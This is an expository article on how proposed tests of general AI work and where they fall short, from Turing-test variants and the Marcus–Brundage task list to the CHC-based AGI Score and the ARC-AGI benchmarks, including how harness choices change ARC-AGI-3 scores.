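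If someone objects that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask more ordinary-looking questions, such as how good a name "Flugblogs" is for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most people would dislike the first, which sounds like "ugh" and "blob", but accept the second, which also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". The interrogator could also ask for ratings of pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places. French thought that a machine would need to have lived as a human to rate these things as people do.

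He also thought nobody could remove such questions from the test without ruining it, because intelligence involves making analogies and sorting things into categories, and people use their associations for both. A being with eyes on its knees would think differently about bicycles and crowded corridors, so an interrogator could identify it as nonhuman, although eye position has nothing essential to do with intelligence.

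The evidence since 2025 counts against French's prediction that only a machine with human experience could pass, at least for the games that researchers run. Language models have never tasted strawberries or fallen off a bicycle, but they have been trained on text by people who have. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Ordinary interrogators in these games also haven't used French's strongest method, which involves surveying 50 people beforehand about invented cereal names.

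French's main conclusion, which doesn't depend on the prediction, is that a machine that fails may be intelligent in a different way, just as a helicopter can fly without resembling a seagull. He also objected that the test is all-or-nothing, while intelligence comes in degrees. Researchers can now report a success rate instead of a pass or fail, but the persona experiment shows that this rate can rise a great deal without any change in the model's abilities.

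### An original work, a cup of coffee and a degree

The Lovelace test assesses creativity rather than imitation. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed it in 2001 and named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. To pass, a machine has to produce something, such as a story, that its designers can't explain from its design. It also has to be able to repeat the process, to show that the result wasn't a fluke.

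The Lovelace test is hard to apply because someone must decide what counts as an explanation. Turing had already wanted to allow for machines that engineers build by experiment and can't satisfactorily describe, which fits today's large neural networks fairly well. Almost any story a model writes would pass if its designers had to trace it through billions of learned numbers, but perhaps none would if they only had to say that the model learned from many other stories. AGI Society's September 2026 comparison lists only "prior GPT evidence" for the Lovelace test, as it does for the imitation game, and no direct result for GPT-6 Astra.

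Steve Wozniak's coffee test has a much clearer standard for passing. A robot must enter an ordinary, unfamiliar home, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, work out which buttons to press, and make a cup. This requires perception, dexterity and knowledge of where people keep things.

Robots have made coffee under easier conditions than the coffee test requires. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot operating a pod machine after it had trained on about ten hours of recordings of people doing so. The robot didn't have to find anything in a stranger's cupboards, so it didn't pass the test. A language model such as Astra can't take the test unless somebody connects it to a robot.

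Ben Goertzel's robot college student test is much broader, requiring a robot to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Like Nilsson's employment test, it relies on an existing institution to set the tasks and the standard. Language models have answered many exam questions in medicine and law, but a student also has to follow lectures, remember last term's work and cooperate with classmates.

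A degree takes years, so this test is a poor guide to current research. In 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy admitted a humanoid robot called Xueba 01 to a four-year doctoral programme in drama. Even if the academy holds it to the same standard as other students, the result won't come until 2029. Models can become unavailable much sooner, as GPT-4.5 did before Jones and Bergen could repeat a five-minute test with a longer time limit.

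### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A list of very different tasks is harder to pass with a system built for only one of them. Marcus and Brundage wrote such a list for a bet at odds of 10 to 1 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus is a scientist and a well-known AI sceptic, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected faster progress. In shortened form, the tasks are:

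1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
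7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, with little or no human help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, with little or no human help.
10. Convert mathematical proofs written for people into a form that a computer can check.

AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The list therefore measures breadth, but it also demands exceptional quality. Three of the tasks are to write a prize-worthy book, write a prize-worthy screenplay, and make a Nobel-level discovery, and a system that does the other seven perfectly still needs one of these to reach eight. Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Very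 few people could do even one of the three prize-level tasks. This makes the list a poor minimum standard for AGI, but eight successes could still be strong evidence of it.

In a comment on Astra quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. At least one of them now looks much closer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. This is good evidence on the tenth task, although that task covers proofs from anywhere in the mathematical literature. If the proof is right, the solution itself is a strong candidate for the ninth. But two different systems did the work, so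 their combined successes don't show that either one is general.

### Built for the test, or unable to take it

The coffee test shows most clearly how a developer can pass by preparing for one task. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it can make coffee almost anywhere, and the same robot might be unable to change a light bulb. Chess also seemed to require general intelligence until IBM built Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A pass is therefore more informative if the developers didn't know what the task would be.

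Failure can be just as hard to interpret. A paralysed professor can't make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and neither can a language model without a robot, but we learn little from this about how well either can reason. A machine may fail the imitation game only because it has the wrong style. Turing admitted that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He called the objection that machines might think in a very different way "a very strong one", and answered only that the objection wouldn't matter if a machine succeeded at the game.

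Turing had a better answer to the worry about specialised machines, which was that questions and answers can introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". In his examples, the interrogator moves from poetry to arithmetic to chess. A program built for chess would fail as soon as the subject changed, and its developers would have no fixed list of topics to prepare for. Jones and Bergen see the same advantage over ordinary benchmarks, since an interrogator can notice a weakness and keep asking about it.

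This reply works for the imitation game but not for the coffee test, and it depends on how interrogators use their freedom. A five-minute game with eight messages can't cover many fields, especially when most of the messages are small talk. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges, rewards for correct verdicts, and games that last for hours. These changes would reveal much more about what a machine can do, but interrogators might also identify it because it knows too much. To avoid penalising it for this, they could mark only the quality of its answers and ignore whether they sound human. They would then need a standard for each ability and a way to combine the marks.

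## Test batteries modelled on human abilities

A test battery is a group of tests that cover a list of abilities. Psychologists use batteries to measure people's intelligence, and since 2023 AI researchers have proposed several for machines. To judge a system's generality from its scores, a tester has to decide which abilities belong on the list, how well a general system should do on each, and how much one very low score matters.

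### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

Level 0 on the performance scale is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, which makes them harder to reach. For writing English, for example, they include only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

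A system can excel at one task and still be narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at Virtuoso level and does nothing else. To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that chatbots such as ChatGPT were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and therefore rated these chatbots "Emerging AGI". Todd says in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of their paper left that rating unchanged.

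Morris and colleagues place Legg's definition of AGI at their Competent level and OpenAI's at their Virtuoso level, so two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may just have different levels in mind.

Morris and colleagues' framework has just two categories of generality, narrow and general, and no list of tasks. They acknowledge that unambiguous ratings would require a standard set of tasks. Without one, nobody can say whether a system has mastered "most" tasks, because the answer depends on how the tester divides them up. Morris and colleagues also want the tasks to be ones that people value, so what counts as general depends partly on people's purposes.

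### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests. The theory puts the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who combined two earlier theories into CHC, is a co-author of the paper.

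Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and made each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI Score". They count a score of 100 per cent as AGI, meaning that the system matches a well-educated adult in every area. Within each area, they divided the points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know and believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out unstated rules from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 for induction and 1 for unstated rules.

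| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas, and GPT-5 in only one, memory storage. A typical question in that area refers to something the user said on an earlier day, such as a grocery list or the ending of a draft novel. Both models stopped learning when their training ended, so they could not form lasting memories from conversations.

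In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought that memory storage was the only gap that needed a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering could close the rest. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 per cent at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the scores still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but would not reach 100 per cent. He also doubted that 100 per cent would be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to benchmark.

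Anyone can produce a new score, because the definition is a list of tasks to grade by hand rather than a fixed set of questions. Evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But two evaluators may give the same system different totals, a drawback that Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its areas in advance, so that a developer can't see the results and then count only the areas where its system did well. It also notes that testers still decide how to weight the areas and how to adapt human tests to machines.

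Hendrycks and colleagues also had some choice over which areas the AGI Score covers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version of the theory. The AGI Score leaves out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but keeps only five areas, one of which covers the senses and movement. McGrew's list also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, whereas the AGI Score counts them separately. If the AGI Score combined them and weighted the resulting nine areas equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61.

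Giving each area equal weight at least avoids accidental weights. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A plain average across all questions therefore counts law almost six times as much as chemistry, although nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

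### How much one gap matters

The AGI Score is the arithmetic mean of scores in ten areas, so a system that scores 100 in nine areas and 0 in the tenth gets 90. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be 0 because one of the scores is 0.

The harmonic mean is stricter still with very low scores. It divides ten by the sum of 1/score for each area. The three rules disagree most when the weakest score is close to 0:

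| Score in the tenth area | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 |
| 50 | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 |

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to one family, in which a single setting determines how heavily low scores count. Fourati averages the results over all the settings from arithmetic to harmonic, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24.

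These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each one with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. With the scores in the earlier table, a replacement of one millionth of full marks gives about 15, while one hundredth of full marks gives 39. Nobody could tell these two levels of memory apart in practice, but choosing the higher one more than doubles the result. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to GPT-5's scores on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because there is no reason why percentages on unrelated scales should agree.

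The averaging rule also affects what a laboratory would work on next. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 and its geometric mean from 0 to 54. A 30-point gain in vision would also add 3 points to the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean would stay at 0. A laboratory could therefore raise the arithmetic mean by working on whichever area was easiest to improve, but it would have to start with memory to raise the geometric mean.

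Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree with Fourati. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which supports a strict scoring rule better than it supports the one they use. They warn that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten area scores alongside the total.

Combining scores with a geometric mean, which is 0 if any score is 0, is only fair if every area is essential. On a test with ten equally weighted areas, a deaf novelist might score 0 for hearing and 100 for everything else. The geometric mean would be 0, although nobody would say that the novelist lacked general intelligence. The arithmetic mean of 90 is much more sensible here, but a machine without any lasting memory could also score 90. To treat the two cases differently, a tester needs evidence about what each ability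 is needed for.

Strict rules also become stricter as the list gets longer, since every extra item is another chance to score 0. Fourati applies the geometric mean within areas too, which lowers GPT-5's score for hearing and speech from 60 to almost 0. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or recognising the separate sounds in words. Fourati concludes that the original score was inflated, but the rule seems more likely to be unsuitable at this level of detail, because a system that transcribes speech well can do something useful with sound.

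Another option is to set a pass mark for each family of abilities, such as memory or social interaction. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes requiring a system's worst result in every family to reach that family's mark. This removes the need for an average, but somebody has to choose the marks.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues gave up the single total in their March 2026 framework. They list ten faculties:

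- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses
- problem solving
- social cognition, which means understanding other people and responding to them appropriately

The last two combine several of the others. The list differs a good deal from the AGI Score's. It has no separate area for mathematics, and it treats speed as something to measure in every faculty rather than as a separate faculty.

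Testing has three stages. Researchers first give the system many tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answers. Next, a large sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks. Finally, the researchers calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty, which gives a cognitive profile of ten percentiles.

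In the earlier example of nine perfect scores and a zero, the profile would show the gap. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in even one faculty to struggle with some real tasks, and a system above the median in all ten to do well in many.

If people's scores on the ten faculties have bell-shaped distributions and correlate with one another at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. Most of the human sample would therefore fail the second standard, which tests breadth against their own median.

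In specialised fields, however, the comparison group makes the standard easier to meet. Most adults with an upper secondary education can't write software, so a system could easily beat the group's median at programming and still be worse than nearly every programmer. The Levels framework would instead compare it with people who can program.

The profile still requires combining scores, because each faculty includes many tasks and researchers need one score per faculty before they can calculate a percentile. Burnell and colleagues suggest either a simple average or a statistical model that takes each task's difficulty into account. A good overall score for memory could therefore hide a serious weakness in one kind of memory.

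Burnell and colleagues also give practical reasons for testing the whole system and not just the model. Companies often don't reveal how their products work, and the model may be hard to separate from its tools. Burnell and colleagues add that human brains also consist of connected parts.

The tools a system is allowed to use can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Burnell and colleagues therefore think researchers will have to decide which tools to allow for each test.

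Hendrycks and colleagues are more critical of such aids, describing internet search and the practice of putting a long record of past work into a model's input as "capability contortions" that hide a weak memory. Their best argument is that a long input becomes expensive and unreliable when a job takes weeks. A tester could check this by giving the system a job of that length, without having to decide which kinds of memory are genuine.

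### Whether human ability areas fit machines

In human intelligence batteries, psychologists put two tests under the same ability because people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. These correlations could be different in another population, and the tests might then belong in different groups.

Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that everyone has to the same degree. If all healthy adults get full marks on a test, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Nearly every adult can remember in the evening what happened in the morning, so designers of human tests have little reason to check. A list of the ways people differ may therefore leave out some basic abilities that machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by including many tasks that adults find easy. Burnell and colleagues rely less on differences between people because they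 also use laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients.

Sühr and colleagues argue that a human test is calibrated for a particular population. A heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm might show 0, but this wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Before anyone interprets a machine's score like a person's, they want evidence of measurement invariance, which means that members of two groups who have the same level of the underlying ability get the same range of scores.

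A simple version of their model is:

score = starting level + (loading × ability) + random error

A test's loading is how much the score rises with each extra unit of ability. Suppose the starting level, the score at zero ability, is 20 for people and the loading is 8, while for language models the starting level is 80 and the loading is 2, perhaps because the models have seen many similar questions. Ignoring random error, a score of 84 then means an ability of 8 in a person and 2 in a model.

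The clearest evidence that human tests can fail in this way comes from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews studies in which language models' answers did not show the five traits that psychologists find in people. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Ability tests may not fail in the same way, because they have right answers and don't ask test-takers to describe themselves.

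The evidence about abilities is more limited, but it also suggests that human categories fit language models poorly. Ilić and Gignac, for example, did not find the four narrower abilities they expected, though their tests left out much of what the theory of human abilities covers.

In GPT-5's results, too, the difference between text and other kinds of input explains a lot that the human categories divide among several areas. Of the 43 points the model missed, 16 were for vision, hearing and speech, and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. It got full marks for working memory with text. It was also fast at reading, writing and arithmetic but slow with images and sound.

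Even the points the model lost for reasoning may partly reflect a problem with vision. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human test of completing patterns, when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. A psychologist would probably take a person's low score on this test as a sign of weak reasoning, but an engineer who drew the same conclusion about a model might waste time improving its reasoning when the problem is its vision.

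Defenders of these batteries reply that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so human abilities are the natural place to start. This is a good reason to use those abilities as a checklist. A system that can't do something nearly every adult can do is less general than an adult in that respect at least, whatever factor analysis of machines would show. But this doesn't show that the list is complete or that every item on it is necessary. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and note that machines have abilities people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers. The AGI Score itself goes beyond ordinary human abilities by giving 3 points for generating images and short videos, since few well-educated adults could produce a realistic video of a person typing.

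Burnell and colleagues also say that their taxonomy describes what a system achieves, not how. A machine can get full marks for memory without storing anything as a brain does. This answers the objection that machines work differently inside, but not Sühr and colleagues' objection, which is about what a score allows us to predict. A student who does well in a calculus exam can almost certainly remember yesterday's lesson, so a teacher can infer more from the result than the exam directly tests. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage. Testers can rely much less on one ability as a sign of another in a machine, so they have to test each one directly.

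The two positions may be compatible. Researchers can record which human tasks a system can do without claiming that the total score measures the same quality in machines as in people. Olawale Salaudeen, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-wrote both the AGI Score paper and the paper that calls for an end to using human tests on AI.

Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how each of the ten faculties relates to success at practical tasks. Researchers first need better tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for these four. Many of the good benchmarks for the other faculties are public, so models may have trained on the answers. Their paper profiles only imaginary systems. Six months later, AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated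 GPT-6 Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The lack of good tests for learning is especially serious because Chollet and others define general intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks.

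## Tests of how fast a system learns: the ARC-AGI series

The best-known tests of learning are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet published the first in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. In every task, the test-taker has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples or by trial and error.

### Skill that data can buy

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill alone, because a developer can raise a system's skill at almost any task by building in the answers or paying for more training. A system trained on fifty years of exam papers may do very well on this year's paper but badly in a subject that has never been examined. Its mark on this year's paper reflects the developer's budget as well as the system's ability to learn. Chollet proposes measuring what ARC Prize summarizes as skill-acquisition efficiency on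 unknown tasks.

For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill on a task with a difficulty of 100 units, and both started with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first needed 90 units of practice, so its efficiency is 100/(10 + 90), or 1. The second needed only 10, so its efficiency is 100/(10 + 10), or 5. If the practice material already contains everything the task requires, the difficulty is close to zero, so even a perfect performance gives an efficiency close to zero.

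Chollet turns this into a measure of intelligence by averaging over a chosen range of tasks, weighting each by how much people value skill at it. His measure therefore needs task weights as much as any other measure does, though he states them openly. Like universal intelligence, it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a workable substitute. Their designers try to equalize test-takers' prior knowledge rather than measure it, by using tasks that require only "core knowledge", such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Nearly every adult has this knowledge, and knowing more facts or languages shouldn't help.

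### A puzzle and a game

The tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are puzzles on coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. One puzzle from the public part of ARC-AGI-1 goes like this:

1. In one example, the first grid has three rows of three squares. The two top corners and the middle of the bottom row are yellow, and the rest are black. The second grid is much larger, with nine rows of nine.
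2. The large grid divides into nine blocks, each the size of the small grid. Three blocks contain a copy of the small pattern and the other six are black.
3. The copies are in the top left, top right and bottom middle, exactly where the small grid is yellow. This suggests a rule, which is to put a copy of the pattern wherever the pattern itself has a coloured square.
4. The other examples have different colours and patterns, and the rule works for them too.
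5. The new grid has six orange squares, so the answer has six copies of it, with 36 orange squares in all. The solver has to get all 81 squares right.

People find such puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, states that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, and that together they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. According to ARC Prize's account of the design, they also tried to make the new puzzles harder to solve by brute force, that is, by searching through huge numbers of possible rules.

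ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player which squares are objects, what the actions do or what counts as winning.

One of the games, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra dealt with it when it could write and run its own programs:

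1. It began with getting around, and wrote a program to find routes through the maze.
2. It then worked out what happens in an encounter with a guard and wrote a second program with the rules of combat.
3. Patrols move, so a route that is safe now may be blocked two turns later. A third program predicted where they would be.
4. A fourth program compared Astra's predictions with what appeared on the screen, so that it could find and correct its mistakes.

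People had to do all this in their heads, yet nine of the 13 who tried tu93 in the foundation's human study finished all nine levels.

### Counting actions

Everyone gets the same amount of experience from a puzzle with three worked examples, but a player in a game can gain more by trying things, so ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience the player used. The score for a level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the number the system took, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25 per cent. Because of the squaring, brute force earns almost no credit. A system that completes the whole game but takes ten times as many actions as a person on every level scores 1 per cent.

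ARC Prize has used two human baselines. At launch in March 2026, the baseline for a level was the second-best result among roughly ten players. In April, the foundation changed it to the median, the result of a typical player. The difference can be large. Suppose ten people finish a level in 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 18, 22, 30 and 41 actions, so that the second-best result is 10 and the median is 16:

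| Actions the system takes | Score against the second-best player | Score against the median player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 39% | 100% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6% |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as the main reason for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky choice at the start put the shortest solution out of reach, and the penalty was heavy when the baseline came from one of the best players. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so a very good result on one level can offset a slightly poor one on another. Together the two changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. AI models were scoring under 1 per cent at the time, and the last row of the table shows how little such inefficient players gain from an easier baseline. A system already close to human efficiency gains much more.

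The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people completed each game. In the data for the 25 public games, players completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did. The human baseline for each level is the median result among people who completed it, so a score of 100 per cent is well above what an ordinary person would get. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

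### Six months from failure to full marks

The first ARC-AGI benchmark remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent on the benchmark's semi-private puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Semi-private puzzles are unpublished, but testing a commercial model involves sending them to the company's computers. ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2 the following March, and the winner of that year's competition solved 24 per cent of it.

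When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The news site The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators took this as a sign of how far AI was from human adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives similarly low scores for the next models, 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, a record at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

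Sol's score had puzzled OpenAI's engineers, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blame the harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Bigio and Sanders turned on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

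The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it leaves company-specific settings out of its official scores to compare models fairly. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features, which for OpenAI are the two settings from July.

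| Released in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March or earlier | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The higher figures for the last three models match ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list that gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. The lower figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

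Many news stories in September compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise in two months. Astra also did far better than Sol with OpenAI's own settings, though Sol's 38.3 per cent was on the public games.

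The foundation's yearly competition has stricter rules and requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25 per cent, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs scored highest in the competition's ARC-AGI-3 games, with 72.56 per cent, and nobody won that part's $700,000 grand prize.

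### What the harness gap measures

Astra has the same weights with and without the adapter. The 37-point difference in score comes from what the software lets the model remember.

The private reasoning matters because each guess in a game builds on earlier ones. A player who works out that the red square is a key will want to remember why, and which other ideas failed. In the Standard harness, the model loses this reasoning unless it writes it down. Astra did this well, inventing a compact notation for each game. In the game s5i5, its notes included a sequence of instructions to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2 and then shorten the first to 1. A model may score low in this harness because it learns slowly, or because it takes poor notes despite learning well.

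Astra's reasoning effort affected its score much less than the harness did. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 per cent even at the setting called "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. If that setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had hardly any to preserve, so the gain must have come mostly from how it handles the record of the game. ARC Prize changed both features at once, so its table can't separate their effects.

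Other harnesses have raised scores even further. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with Schema, compared with 13.3 in the Standard harness and 38.3 with OpenAI's settings. Part of this gain comes from Schema rerunning any game that scored below 80, with higher reasoning effort, and keeping the better result, whereas the human testers had one attempt. The games were also public, so the designers could study them. But the reruns can hardly account for most of an 82-point difference. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with a harness from the chip company Nvidia.

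These results show that the harness caused at least some of the models' failure, and nobody could have known how much from the official scores. By July, a model that officially scored 7.8 per cent could learn most of the public games when given a better way to keep track of them. The March scores of under 1 per cent are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that the models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game.

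Both sides have a good case. OpenAI's settings are closer to how people use its models. They are also closer to the conditions of the human test in one important way, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is a better basis for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under that harness's restrictions. That is reasonable to expect of a general learner, but it requires the system to manage its own memory in a way that no human tester had to.

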